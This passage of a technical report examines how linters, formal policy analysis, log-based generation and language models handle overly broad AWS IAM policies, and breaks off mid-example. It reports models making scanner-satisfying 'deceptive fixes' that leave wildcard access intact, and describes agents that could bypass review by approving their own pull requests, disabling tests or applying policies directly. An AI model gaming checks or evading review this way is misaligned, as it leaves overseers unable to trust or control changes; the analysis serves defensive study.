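Most automated checks should catch a policy that allows every action on every resource, but they often miss policies that are too broad in smaller ways. How much they miss depends on the kind of check. Policy linters compare the text of a policy with a list of bad patterns. Logical analysis covers every request a policy allows, but someone has to specify which requests it should allow. Log-based tools propose a policy based on the requests a program has already sent, so the policy leaves out permissions for anything the program hasn't done yet.

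### Rules that match text

According to Filieri and colleagues, the linter Parliament checks policies for syntax errors and known bad patterns, while Checkov checks deployment templates for misconfigurations. Trivy and KICS also scan templates. These tools don't analyze the program's code, so they can flag a permission that looks risky but can't determine whether the program needs it.

The judgement depends on how literally someone wrote the rule. Datadog's *IAM policy grants full permissions* documents a rule for Terraform that flags statements allowing the action "*" on the resource "*". The page shows this statement as a secure alternative:

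```json
"Action": [
  "ec2:*",
  "s3:*",
  "lambda:*",
  "cloudwatch:*"
],
"Effect": "Allow",
"Resource": "SomeResource"
```

"SomeResource" is a placeholder. The statement could be fairly narrow if a developer replaced it with a specific resource, but they could also replace it with "*". Datadog says its similar rule for CloudFormation flags only statements with both wildcards. An assistant told to clear the finding could therefore swap "*" for four service-level wildcards, and the program would keep full control of those four services across the account.

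A policy can even allow almost everything without an asterisk in its actions. AWS policies accept a NotAction field, which covers every action except those it lists:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "NotAction": "s3:DeleteBucket",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

This statement lets its holder attach AdministratorAccess to its own role, yet it has no Action field for Datadog's rule to match.

Aqua Security's *IAM policy should avoid use of wildcards* describes a stricter rule in tfsec, an older Terraform scanner from the company that makes Trivy. Its example of an insecure policy allows s3:* on "*", which Datadog's rule would miss. But a rule against every asterisk would also flag policies that need one, such as the exact policy for the upload function.

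Other rules look for dangerous actions by name. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS IAM Policy permission may cause privilege escalation misconfiguration detected in code* lists seven IAM actions that can lead to escalation, including iam:AttachRolePolicy and iam:PutRolePolicy. The list ends with "etc." and doesn't name iam:PassRole, so it's unclear from the documentation whether the rule would catch the deployment policy from the previous section.

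AWS has its own free linter, the policy validation in IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *IAM policy validation check reference* lists well over a hundred checks, including several for mistakes that models make. One flags action names that don't exist and suggests a valid name for common mistakes, so it should catch a guess such as s3:HeadBucket. Another flags condition keys that are invalid for a service, such as the redshift-data:DbName that Claude Opus 4.6 made up. These checks help with policies that are too narrow to work. They can't detect a missing kms:GenerateDataKey permission, because the policy's text doesn't show that the bucket uses encryption.

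The list also has six security warnings about iam:PassRole. One covers a statement that names the action and allows it on "*", as the deployment policy does. Another covers a statement with "*" as both the action and the resource, which includes iam:PassRole without naming it. The advice for that warning is to name the resources or add the iam:PassedToService condition. Adding only the condition to the deployment policy would leave the path to administrator access open.

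AWS's list of checks has none named for service-level wildcards such as s3:*, so a policy that allows s3:* on every bucket will probably pass validation without a warning that it is too broad.

### Turning policies into formulas

Zelkova, a tool from AWS, analyses which requests a policy allows, however the author worded it. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes how it translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for the requests the policy allows and false for all others. The formula has variables for the caller, the action and the resource, and more for any conditions.

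Each statement becomes a set of requirements that a request must meet together. Zelkova joins the Allow statements with "or", because one match is enough, then excludes anything that a Deny statement matches. Here are simplified formulas for two policies for the upload function. E is the exact policy and N is a broader one that allows s3:* on "*":

```text
E = (action is s3:PutObject
       and resource starts with arn:aws:s3:::example-uploads/)
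    or
    (action is kms:GenerateDataKey
       and resource is the encryption key
       and the request came through S3)

N = (action starts with s3:)
    or
    (action is kms:GenerateDataKey
       and resource is the encryption key
       and the request came through S3)
```

The first part of N has no requirement for the resource, since any resource matches "*".

To test whether N stays within E, Zelkova uses a solver to search for a request that N allows and E does not. Deleting a file from another application's bucket is one such request. N also allows every request that E allows, so N is more permissive than E.

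This method can catch excess permissions that are hard to see in a policy's text. Backes and colleagues give two policies for a message queue that differ by one prefix. Both allow anyone to send messages if the request comes from a particular source. In one, the condition has the prefix ForAllValues, which makes it true when a request has no source, so anyone can send messages by leaving the source out. A rule that only checks whether a condition is present would pass both policies, while Zelkova correctly marks the one with the prefix as open to the public. A linter can catch this too once someone has written a rule for it, and AWS's validation list now has a check for ForAllValues.

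The reference doesn't have to be a program's minimal policy. It can express a single rule that many different policies must obey. Backes and colleagues describe a university that wants files in certain buckets to be readable only from its own network. The administrator writes a reference policy with two statements:

- Reading a file is allowed if the request comes from the university's network.
- Every other action is allowed.

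A policy that allows nothing beyond this reference policy obeys the rule, but it could still let students delete every file, because the reference policy lets anyone delete files.

Pattern matching with wildcards makes the problem PSPACE-complete, so some policies could take impractically long to analyse. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. If they all run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, it returns "unknown".

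### The custom checks in IAM Access Analyzer

AWS customers can make such comparisons with the custom policy checks in IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced the first of these checks, and AWS (2024) added checks for public access and for access to critical resources. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes three current operations, each of which depends on something the customer provides.

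| Check | What the customer provides besides the policy | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| New access | An earlier version of the policy, or a reference policy | The policy allows nothing that the other one refuses |
| Access not granted | A list of forbidden actions, resources or both | The policy allows none of the listed access |
| Public access | The type of resource, such as an S3 bucket | The policy doesn't make that type of resource public |

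Developers can run the checks in a code editor or in a deployment pipeline that stops when a check fails. According to AWS, the checks accept plain policies, CloudFormation templates and Terraform plans. AWS charges for each new-access check.

The check for new access takes conditions into account. In an example from AWS, a new version of a policy allows the same actions as the old one but omits a condition, so it fails the check. The overpermissioning factor would be the same for both versions.

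When a developer edits a policy in the AWS console, the check uses the existing version as the reference. In the repair loop, even a correct repair of a missing permission grants new access, so adding s3:GetObject on one bucket fails the check, as does adding "*" on "*". The archiving program described earlier needed five exact repairs, so a reviewer would have to approve five failures and may not read the fifth closely after approving four. But if a role already has "*" on "*", a new policy with s3:* on every bucket passes because it allows nothing new.

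A fixed reference avoids both problems, but someone has to write it. AWS provides sample reference policies for *CheckNoNewAccess*. These can express general rules, but AWS can't know which buckets a company's archiving program should use. If the assistant that wrote the policy also writes the reference, it may make the same mistake in both.

The check for forbidden access needs less preparation, because a company can list what no ordinary program should have. According to AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted*, if the list contains only actions, the check fails when the policy allows any of them on any resource. If it contains only resources, the check fails when the policy allows any action on any of them. If it contains both, the check fails only when the policy allows a listed action on a listed resource.

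The choice matters for the deployment policy. A company that forbids iam:PassRole everywhere would also block the safer repair, which lets the job pass only upload-role. The company could instead name the resources it wants to protect, which in the example are the account-setup role and the function that already runs under it (called project-setup here):

```json
{
  "actions": ["iam:PassRole", "lambda:UpdateFunctionCode"],
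  "resources": [
    "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/account-setup",
    "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111122223333:function:project-setup"
  ]
}
```

The table applies both lists to the five versions of the deployment policy from the previous section.

| Lambda actions allowed | Roles the job may pass | Result if iam:PassRole is forbidden everywhere | Result with the list above |
|---|---|---|---|
| lambda:* on all functions | All | Fail | Fail |
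| lambda:* on all functions | upload-role | Fail | Fail |
| lambda:* on the upload function | All | Fail | Fail |
| lambda:* on the upload function | upload-role | Fail | Pass |
| lambda:UpdateFunctionCode on the upload function | None | Pass | Pass |

The longer list separates the three policies that lead to administrator access from the two that don't, but only because its author knew about the dangerous role and function. If an engineer creates another administrator role and nobody adds it to the list, the check will miss a policy that can pass the new role. Listing the two resources without any actions would also cover methods the author hadn't thought of, but it would block a job that only reads the function's settings.

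Some failures could be false alarms, because AWS says that a policy that fails "might allow" some or all of the listed access, while one that passes "doesn't allow" any of it.

The public-access check doesn't apply to the policies that assistants usually write for programs. AWS says it covers resource policies, which engineers attach to things such as buckets, queues and encryption keys. It also covers a role's trust policy, so it is useful when an assistant has fixed a trust error by letting everyone assume a role, but it won't flag s3:* in a permissions policy.

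A separate function of Access Analyzer checks for the same problem after deployment. It identifies buckets, roles and other resources that a company has shared with outsiders, according to AWS. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes its method, which condenses a complicated policy into short statements of who has access.

### One policy at a time

The custom checks analyze one policy document, but AWS considers all applicable policies when deciding whether to allow a request. A narrowly scoped policy can pass every check even if the same role also has the AdministratorAccess policy attached.

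Combining the results of separate checks doesn't always solve this. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace that requests read access to a bucket in another company's account. The bucket's policy names Ace's account but not Ace itself, and Ace's own policy allows the request. AWS grants it because the bucket's owner has delegated access to the account, which has passed that access on to Ace.

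Zelkova would report that Ace's policy allows the request and that the bucket's policy, read by itself, doesn't mention Ace. Someone who required both policies to allow the request would wrongly conclude that Ace has no access. But one policy isn't always enough, because when Ace and the bucket are in different accounts, the bucket's owner must also grant access.

Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models these delegations and uses Zelkova for the individual policies. They tested it against the real authorization engine and AWS's documentation, and the unusual cases they found led AWS to correct the documentation. Several AWS applications use it internally. The tool can determine what a set of policies allows together, but a company would still have to say which of that access is excessive.

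### Policies proposed from logs

IAM Access Analyzer can also draft a policy from a role's past activity. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the tool reads up to 90 days of records from CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests. It lists the actions and services the role used and produces a template, which an engineer completes and attaches in place of the broad policy.

The method needs no rules or reference, but it needs a running program. Filieri and colleagues point out that developers must first deploy with a permissive policy and narrow it later. A narrow policy would stop the program at its first missing permission, so the log would not show which permissions it needed after that. The broad policy therefore stays in force throughout the observation period, and remains afterwards if nobody narrows it.

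The proposal leaves out permissions for anything the program didn't do in that period. AWS Fundamentals cites an engineer's example of code that saves a crash report to S3 only when an outside service returns an unusual error. The error never occurred during testing, so the generated policy lacked the permission, and the company would find this out during a real failure. AWS recommends choosing the shortest possible period to speed up generation, which makes such gaps more likely. A week of logs would probably miss a monthly cleanup task, and even 90 days could miss a yearly one.

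A policy generated from logs can also grant too much access. The log includes requests from approaches the developer tried and abandoned, and the generator reviews both successful and refused requests. AWS doesn't say how the generator treats refused requests, but if it turns them into permissions, the proposed policy could allow a mistaken request that AWS had rightly blocked.

Two gaps in AWS's generator affect the examples used so far:

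- **File uploads.** CloudTrail treats reading and writing S3 files as "data events", and the generator doesn't identify individual actions in these. It may report that the upload function used S3, but the engineer has to add s3:PutObject by hand.
- **Passing roles.** CloudTrail has no entry for iam:PassRole, so the generator never includes it.

In *Unable to generate policy with access analyzer*, a question on AWS's user forum, someone created a database table, stored an item in it and downloaded a file from S3, but the generated policy was always empty. The limit on data events would explain why the policy lacked permission to store the item and download the file. It would not explain the missing permission to create the table, because that action did appear in the log.

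An engineer who fills these gaps in a hurry can make the policy too permissive again. The generated template has placeholders for resources, and replacing them with "*" is quicker than looking up each ARN. AWS Fundamentals relays a complaint that generated policies contain the names of test resources, which wouldn't work in the live system. This doesn't match AWS's description of placeholders, but the engineer has to supply the right names in either case. Similarly, if the template lists a service such as S3 without any actions, the engineer may just enter s3:*.

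If the deployment job only published new code, it never needed iam:PassRole, and a proposed policy without that permission is an improvement. If the job created functions, it needs the permission and will fail with an access-denied error under the proposed policy. A developer who gives that error to an assistant could end up with iam:PassRole on every role again.

### Four policies under each check

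The table compares the exact policy for the upload function, two broader versions of it and the original deployment policy. The s3:* version allows all S3 actions on every bucket and keeps the KMS statement from the exact policy. The new-access check compares the upload function's policies with the exact policy, and the deployment policy with one that allows updating only that function's code. The verdicts come from the tools' documentation, not from running the tools.

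| Check | Exact upload policy | s3:* | "*" on "*" | lambda:* and iam:PassRole on "*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog rule for full permissions | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Aqua Security rule against wildcards | Depends on how it treats the asterisk after the bucket name | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| AWS policy validation | No warning about breadth | No warning about breadth | Warning about passing roles | Warning about passing roles |
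| New access, compared with the reference | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| iam:PassRole forbidden everywhere | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Log-based generation | May propose S3, without naming s3:PutObject | Same proposal | Same proposal | May propose Lambda permissions, without iam:PassRole |

Datadog's rule catches only the full wildcard, but each scanner has many rules, and another rule might catch the other policies.

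AWS's validation and the list of forbidden actions both catch the deployment policy but miss s3:*. They miss it because they are aimed at privilege escalation, and s3:* doesn't lead directly to administrator access. A company that stores customer data in S3 would need other checks. For example, it could add s3:PutBucketPolicy to the forbidden list, so that the s3:* policy would fail and the exact policy would still pass.

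The new-access check gave the most precise results, but it compared each policy with a perfect reference policy. A company that already had such a reference for every program could use it as the policy.

Log-based generation produces the same proposed policy for all three upload policies because the function sends the same requests under each. Someone has to compare that proposal with the current policy to see how broad the current policy is.

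### Detection and false-alarm rates

There appear to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for the IAM rules in Parliament, Checkov, Trivy or KICS. To measure them, researchers would need a set of policies whose excess permissions they already knew. Shaw's study didn't establish which findings were correct, and the nine repairs in *TerraProbe* show that the checks miss some problems, but not how often. Backes and colleagues report Zelkova's speed and heavy use, but not the share of its warnings that engineers accepted.

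A rough estimate based on Yeboah-Duako and Datta's survey of public applications is that a rule as literal as Datadog's would catch at most about 5% of the applications with action wildcards, while a rule against service-level wildcards would catch at least 89%.

Even the stricter rule would miss most applications with unneeded permissions. The researchers found unneeded permissions in about 376 applications, and only about 109 of these had a wildcard in their actions. The other 267 listed their unneeded actions by name, which a rule about action wildcards can't detect, so on these figures the rule could catch at most 29% of applications with unneeded permissions. The researchers probably missed some unneeded permissions among the 184 applications with action wildcards. If all 184 had some, the rule could catch up to 41%.

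The estimate is crude, and people probably wrote most of these policies, while models may write them differently. In the chatbot test, service-level wildcards seemed to cause much of the excess in Claude Opus 4.6's policies, so a rule against them might catch a larger share of excess actions in model-written policies.

False alarms are harder to estimate. A rule against any asterisk in the resource field would flag 79.8% of the surveyed applications, but the survey doesn't show how many of those could have used a narrower pattern.

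## Can policies be generated or repaired more reliably than by asking a model alone?

Yes, but the policies improve more in how consistent they are than in how narrow they are. IAM Policy Autopilot derives policies from source code and produces the same policy every time for the same code. Its policies worked for 9 of 10 small applications and 11 of 12 chatbot handlers. But it allowed at least twice as many actions as the small applications needed, and it put wildcards in the resource fields. Language models missed many weaknesses when they reviewed infrastructure code, and some of their repairs removed a scanner's warning but left the excess access in place. Pairing a model with a checking tool helps, but only for requirements that someone has written down.

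### From source code to policy

IAM Policy Autopilot uses static analysis, which means that it examines a program's code without running it. Filieri and colleagues built it for Python, Java, Go, and TypeScript or JavaScript. It works in four steps:

1. It searches the code for AWS SDK calls and identifies the service and operation behind each one.
2. It looks up each operation in a table of further requests that AWS services send on the caller's behalf. It adds those requests, looks them up too, and stops when no new ones appear.
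3. It uses AWS's Service Authorization Reference to map every operation to actions and resource types.
4. It writes the policy, combining statements that have the same resources and conditions, and starts a second document if the first would exceed the length limit.

A text search isn't enough for the first step, because 1,257 of the 14,283 operation names belong to more than one service. TagResource belongs to 256. In Python, `put_object` could be a call to S3 or to MediaStore, a storage service for video. The tool tells the two apart by their arguments, since only the S3 version takes a bucket. In the other languages, it relies mainly on the imported package or the declared type of the client.

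The code of the upload function contains one SDK call, and the second step adds another:

```text
Found in the code:      S3 PutObject
After the first lookup: S3 PutObject, KMS GenerateDataKey
After the second:       nothing new, so the search ends
```

The reference lists six actions for PutObject and one for GenerateDataKey. In the finished policy, the six actions apply to every object in every bucket, and the KMS action applies to every key if the request comes through S3. To turn this into the exact policy shown earlier, a developer would remove five actions, most of which cover options such as tags and legal holds, and fill in the names of the bucket and the KMS key.

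The tool doesn't detect that this bucket uses encryption. In AWS's announcement of the tool, Yin and Kennedy explain that it adds the KMS permission so that uploads work whatever the bucket's encryption settings. This gives some programs a permission they don't need, but it avoids the failure that Claude Opus 4.6 almost always ran into when a program did need it.

Each action has an explanation giving the file and line of the call behind it, or the chain of triggered requests, so a reviewer can check why the permission is there. This is difficult with a policy that a model wrote in one attempt.

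The output stays the same only as long as the tool and AWS's reference don't change. For a very similar upload function, the policy in the announcement has one S3 action instead of six, two KMS actions instead of one, and no condition on the KMS statement.

### How well the generated policies worked

Filieri and colleagues tested the tool on the same ten small applications they had used to test the model. They also tested iamfast, an older tool that derives policies from code but doesn't add triggered requests.

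| Tool and language | Applications that worked | Mean overpermissioning factor | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM Policy Autopilot, TypeScript, Java and Go | 9 of 10 | 2.2 | 97% | 50% to 51% |
| IAM Policy Autopilot, Python | 9 of 10 | 4.4 | 97% | 27% |
| iamfast, Java and Go | 1 of 10 | 0.8 | 76% | 93% |

iamfast aims for a narrow policy, and nearly everything it allowed was necessary. But nine of the ten applications failed because it doesn't account for indirect permissions. IAM Policy Autopilot instead includes every action that a call might require. It may have done worse in Python because Python code often doesn't state which service a client belongs to, so the tool could keep permissions for several services.

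The one failure occurred in all four languages. The application ran a query through the Redshift data service, and the table of triggered requests lacked the entry for redshift:GetClusterCredentials. The researchers have since added it. The 90% success rate is no better than the model's with its best prompts, but the model's rate fell as low as 19% with others.

In the chatbot test, the tool's policies allowed 586 actions across the 12 handlers, 37% fewer than the 937 allowed by the developers' policies. The paper's abstract gives the difference as "about 60% fewer". That figure may come from the reverse comparison, since the developers' policies allowed 60% more actions than the tool's.

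Seven of the 12 handlers received 60 to 62 actions each, even though their jobs range from deleting a document to crawling websites. This is probably because they import much of the same shared library, and the tool grants permissions for every AWS call in the files it receives, whether or not the handler reaches it. For create-aurora-workspace, the tool allowed 60 actions, nearly three times the developers' 22. It would have allowed more if the researchers hadn't written a separate program to select only the files each handler imports.

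### What the tool can't see

The tool fills in a resource name only if it can find one. Bucket and table names often come from settings that exist only after deployment, so the version in the paper replaced them with wildcards. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026) reports that since May the tool can match a bucket defined in Terraform to the call in the code and name that bucket in the policy. The paper doesn't measure how much this narrows the policies, and it couldn't have helped the chatbot because the chatbot's developers used a different deployment tool.

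If one function uses several files in the same directory, PrivLess, a tool from Yeboah-Duako and Datta, writes a single statement for everything under that path. The policy then covers future files in the directory without granting access to the rest of the bucket.

Wrapped calls are a more serious problem for IAM Policy Autopilot. It recognises only direct SDK calls, so wrapped ones can leave a policy too narrow to work. The chatbot's api-handler read its configuration through a third-party library, so the tool missed the call and left out the permission. It also misses calls whose names the program builds at runtime.

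The table of triggered requests is also incomplete. AWS experts compile it by hand. A missing entry leads to a missing permission, as with Redshift, and an outdated entry leads to an unnecessary permission. The researchers are working on a system that would build the table from traces of real requests between AWS services.

The tool writes only identity-based policies, so a developer still has to write any bucket policy or key policy separately. Until recently, it covered only running applications. In August 2026, AWS announced that the tool can also generate a policy for deploying the infrastructure itself (*IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files*, 2026). A reviewer of a deployment policy should look first at which roles the deployment job may pass, since that permission can lead to administrator access.

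### Use by coding assistants

Coding assistants can call the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. AWS (2026) added one-click installation for Kiro, its own coding assistant, in February. According to a copy of the project's instructions on Glama, a directory of MCP tools, the assistant can make three kinds of request:

- `generate_application_policies` derives a policy from source files.
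- `generate_policy_for_access_denied` proposes a policy for an access-denied error.
- `fix_access_denied` applies such a fix to the AWS account, and is the only one of the three that needs AWS credentials.

Even when the tool generates a policy reliably, the assistant can change it afterwards. The announcement warns about this, and it happens in the announcement's own example. An assistant called Cline asks the tool for a policy for the upload function, then writes a CloudFormation template. Cline improves the policy by replacing the wildcards for buckets and keys with the specific bucket and key. But it also makes the logging permissions slightly too broad, allowing them in any region and any account, when the tool had limited them to one region and one account.

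Filieri and colleagues left tests with coding agents to future work, so their results apply to policies that come straight from the tool. An assistant might narrow these policies, broaden them or never call the tool, and no one has measured how often each happens.

### Models as reviewers

A second model could review a policy before anyone applies it, but the available evidence gives little reason to rely on this. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could find "security smells", patterns that often indicate a weakness, in scripts for the server configuration tools Ansible and Puppet. Both models are now old, and the scripts did not include IAM policies.

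The researchers manually checked 430 scripts from GitHub and found smells in 341. In a general prompt, they asked the model to analyse the code "from a security perspective". In a guided prompt, they told it to identify the scripting tool, list the smells that apply to that tool, and check the code and comments for each one.

| Measure on GitHub scripts | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
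| Smells detected, general prompt | 42% | 51% |
| F1 score, general prompt | 58% | 66% |
| F1 score, guided prompt | 89% | 74% |

The guided prompt helped mostly with problems unrelated to permissions. About nine-tenths of ChatGPT's additional detections, as estimated from the detection rates for each type of smell, were hard-coded secrets or suspicious comments, such as a "TODO" next to an insecure setting. The prompt included a specific instruction to check comments.

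Guidance lowered both models' F1 scores for "admin by default", the smell closest to an overly broad policy, on both kinds of script.

| Model and scripts | Cases | F1, general prompt | F1, guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Ansible | 5 | 30.8% | 10.2% |
| ChatGPT, Puppet | 4 | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Gemini, Ansible | 5 | 58.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemini, Puppet | 4 | 85.7% | 75.0% |

With guidance, each model found one of the five Ansible cases and raised roughly 15 false alarms. Nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the researchers' other dataset showed a similar pattern. Among 19 cases from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, guidance reduced ChatGPT's detections from 12 to seven and Gemini's from 11 to nine. A likely reason is that whether access is excessive depends on what a program needs, which a script may not show, while a password is visible in the code.

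The reviews also rarely included a repair. On the GitHub scripts, ChatGPT offered corrected code in 15% of cases and Gemini in 5%. In nearly all other cases, the models gave general recommendations.

The models also often failed to flag problems in their own scripts. Only 7% of their scripts for deliberately risky scenarios were secure, while 75% of ChatGPT's and 56% of Gemini's were insecure and came without a warning. When the researchers asked for secure code, these shares fell to 44% and 34%, mainly because the models added more warnings. Developers who assume that a script without a warning is secure would often be wrong.

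### Repairs that satisfy only the scanner

A policy linter gives a model a clear goal, but the model can sometimes satisfy the linter without fixing the problem. *TerraProbe* tested this by giving each of three models a Terraform file and one Checkov finding, and asking for a minimal patch that addressed only that finding. The prompt didn't explain the rule's purpose, and the models had one attempt. The study evaluated 96 repairs from each model, 28 of them to files with a deliberately inserted fault and 68 to real files from GitHub.

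They applied five layers of tests, none of which deployed anything:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original finding is gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Checkov reports no findings at all | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Terraform accepts the file's structure | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Terraform can plan the deployment | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| The plan can be compared with the original | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

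The drop from the first row to the second is weak evidence about the repairs, because the models were prompted to leave unrelated resources alone, so any other findings in the file would have remained. The planning failures are also partly due to the test environment, which couldn't load the dependencies of many real files even before the repair.

People examined the repairs that reached the last layer. All 23 of Gemini's repairs to the inserted faults were genuine. Of its 14 repairs to the real files, three were genuine, one left the finding in place, and ten removed the finding but left the fault. GPT-4o produced nine repairs of this last kind out of 14, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced eight. The paper calls them "deceptive fixes", though it has no evidence that the models intended to deceive.

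Gemini's 71% rate of deceptive repairs depends heavily on which files reached the last layer. When the researchers supplied some of the missing dependencies, they could examine 31 more of its repairs to real files. Of these, 28 were genuine and none was deceptive, which lowers the deceptive share to 22% of all 45 repairs.

Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive repairs involved wildcards in access policies. In one, the original policy allowed s3:* on every resource. The model split the statement in two and named a specific resource in the first part, but the second part kept the wildcard, so the access was as broad as before. Other repairs did much the same with wildcards for EC2, Lambda and KMS.

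One repair narrowed permissions considerably, although the paper reports that they stayed the same or got worse in every case. The repair replaced `iam:*` with `iam:Get*` and kept the resource wildcard. This removed the permissions that lead directly to administrator access, such as attaching `AdministratorAccess` to a role. The repair was incomplete, since the new policy still allows reading the details of every role.

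The paper reports that all ten repairs passed every automated test, but also that nine of them introduced a new Checkov finding, which would make them fail the second test. It gives the rule's identifier as CKV2_AWS_11, which appears to refer to a rule about network traffic logs, not IAM wildcards. Someone should check the published files before relying on these nine cases.

The new findings could still serve as a warning. A pipeline that held back any repair with a new finding would have stopped nine of the ten deceptive repairs, but also ten of the 23 genuine repairs to inserted faults. The researchers suggest another filter that searches the Terraform plan for IAM statements whose resource is "*". They say it would catch all nine wildcard cases, but they describe one of these as a bucket policy, which the filter doesn't search. It would also flag statements that need "*" because their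 actions, such as s3:ListAllMyBuckets, can't be limited to particular resources.

### A model that drafts and a tool that checks

A more reliable approach is to have the model draft the policy and a separate tool test what the draft allows. Several systems do this, and they differ mainly in what they compare the draft with.

CloudFix, the repair system from Hall and colleagues described earlier, checks a policy against a list of requests that the policy should allow or deny. A model revises the policy after each failed check. If no version decides every request correctly, CloudFix returns the best version.

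A full repair guarantees the right decision only for the requests on the list. Suppose the list for the upload function marks s3:PutObject on its bucket as allowed and s3:DeleteObject as denied. A policy that allows s3:Put* on every bucket would pass, although it also lets the function change who may use each bucket. The person writing the list has to think of the dangerous requests in advance.

*AiIAM* (Scheller and Gomez, 2024) presented Vapor Lock, an open-source tool in which a model writes a policy from a plain-English description and AWS's IAM Access Analyzer validates it. This validation should catch invented action names but probably not `s3:*` on every bucket. A separate function narrows existing policies using CloudTrail logs, without a model.

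The system in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* also checks the draft against the original request. It writes Rego rules and gives the model up to three rounds to fix compilation errors and linter findings. If the request contains a phrase such as "their own records" but the rules have no ownership condition, the system reports the omission to the model. This addresses the missing restrictions described earlier, but only for types of wording the developers anticipated.

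The system's tests are limited evidence that a policy is correct, because a rule with a wrong extra condition could still pass. The model proposes example requests that the policy should allow, but the system then changes them to fit the generated rules by adding any fields those rules require.

Static analysis could supply a better reference policy. Filieri and colleagues suggest that IAM Policy Autopilot could provide the actions and a model could fill in the resource names and conditions. A company could then use Access Analyzer's new-access check to confirm that the model's policy allows nothing beyond Autopilot's. In the Cline example, this check would accept the specific bucket and key but reject the broader logging permission.

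The check would not show whether the program still works, so the developer would also need to run it. In the chatbot test, Claude Opus 4.6 restricted a permission to the wrong parameter name, and a policy with that mistake could pass the check because it is narrower than the reference. No published test of this combination appears to exist.

*ALPS* (2026) adds a permission check at runtime. It uses static analysis to list the permissions a function needs, then has a language model insert code into the function that blocks any SDK call needing a permission not on the list, even if someone later broadens the IAM policy. This probably wouldn't stop an intruder who copied the role's credentials and used them elsewhere, because the check runs only inside the function and AWS would still apply the broad policy to the intruder's requests.

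| Method | What a successful result guarantees | What a person must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| IAM Policy Autopilot | Each action comes from a recognised call or a listed dependency | The right source files, missing resource names and permissions for wrapped calls |
| Review by a model | Nothing | A check of each finding, and a search for what the model missed |
| Repair until a linter's finding disappears | One rule no longer matches the file | A judgement of what the policy still allows |
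| Model's draft with AWS validation | The policy is valid and triggers none of AWS's known warnings | A judgement of whether it is too broad |
| Model's draft with a list of requests | The policy decides every listed request correctly | The list, including dangerous requests to deny |
| Model's draft with a reference policy | The policy allows nothing beyond the reference | The reference and a test that the program works |

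Often nobody has written a list or a reference. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) argues that formal methods should then be used to work out which requests a policy allows, because models make subtle mistakes even when given a precise description. In one of its examples, a policy is meant to give access only to .mp3 files in one folder and .txt files in another, using a Deny statement that covers every other resource. Testing a few file names can't prove that every other file is off limits.

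## What changes when an agent applies the policies it writes?

When an agent applies its own policies, AWS can start enforcing a policy that nobody has read. If the policy is too broad, only limits that someone else set beforehand can contain it. In the public incidents so far, agents did damage with access that people had given them. There appears to be no public report of an agent making a policy too broad on a live system, though Anthropic says its software blocked an attempt to grant an administrator role.

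### Who can stop a bad policy

A company can involve an AI system in policy changes in three ways:

- **Text only.** The assistant writes a policy, and a developer copies it into the project or the AWS console.
- **Reviewed change.** The agent edits the policy file in the code repository and opens a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect before it joins the main version. Once a reviewer approves it, a deployment pipeline applies it under the pipeline's own role.
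- **Direct application.** The agent changes the policy in the AWS account itself, using credentials it holds.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a bad policy before it takes effect | Who can undo it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The developer who copies it | Anyone who finds it in a later check |
| Reviewed change | The reviewer, or an automated test in the pipeline | Anyone who finds it in a later check |
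| Direct application | Nobody, unless an earlier limit blocks the request | Whoever sees an alert or notices the damage |

The repair function in IAM Policy Autopilot falls between only writing a policy and applying it directly, because it changes the account only after the developer approves. According to NewReleases' *github awslabs/iam-policy-autopilot 0.2.2*, it now blocks the repair if the assistant's software can't ask the user for confirmation. The tool derives the policy from the error message, and the assistant can change only the resource. The assistant therefore can't add unrelated actions, but it could still widen the resource if the developer doesn't notice.

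Approval can be very quick. In the example Usuda published, the command-line version displays the role, the action and the resource, followed by the prompt "Apply this fix now?" Typing "y" adds the permission to the live role. The developer, who wants the program to work, is the only reviewer.

An agent can also apply its own changes directly, even where review is required, if it can do the reviewer's part. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model checks actions instead of the user. Anthropic says this mode blocks several actions by default that could bypass review or testing, including approving the agent's own pull request, merging one that no person has approved, disabling the pipeline's tests, and posting the comment "atlantis apply", which tells Atlantis, a deployment tool, to carry out a Terraform change.

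Auto mode lets the agent push code straight to the repository's main branch, although it checks what the push contains. If a pipeline deploys everything on that branch and the repository doesn't require a review, one push could put a new policy into effect. Requiring a review through the repository's branch protection settings prevents this, regardless of what the agent's own software allows.

Developers often turn off confirmation prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. An agent can change AWS policies through shell commands, so a developer who turns off these prompts on a computer with AWS credentials may have unintentionally let the agent apply policies directly.

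### Why the policy doesn't limit the agent

Suppose an agent's role contains this statement:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
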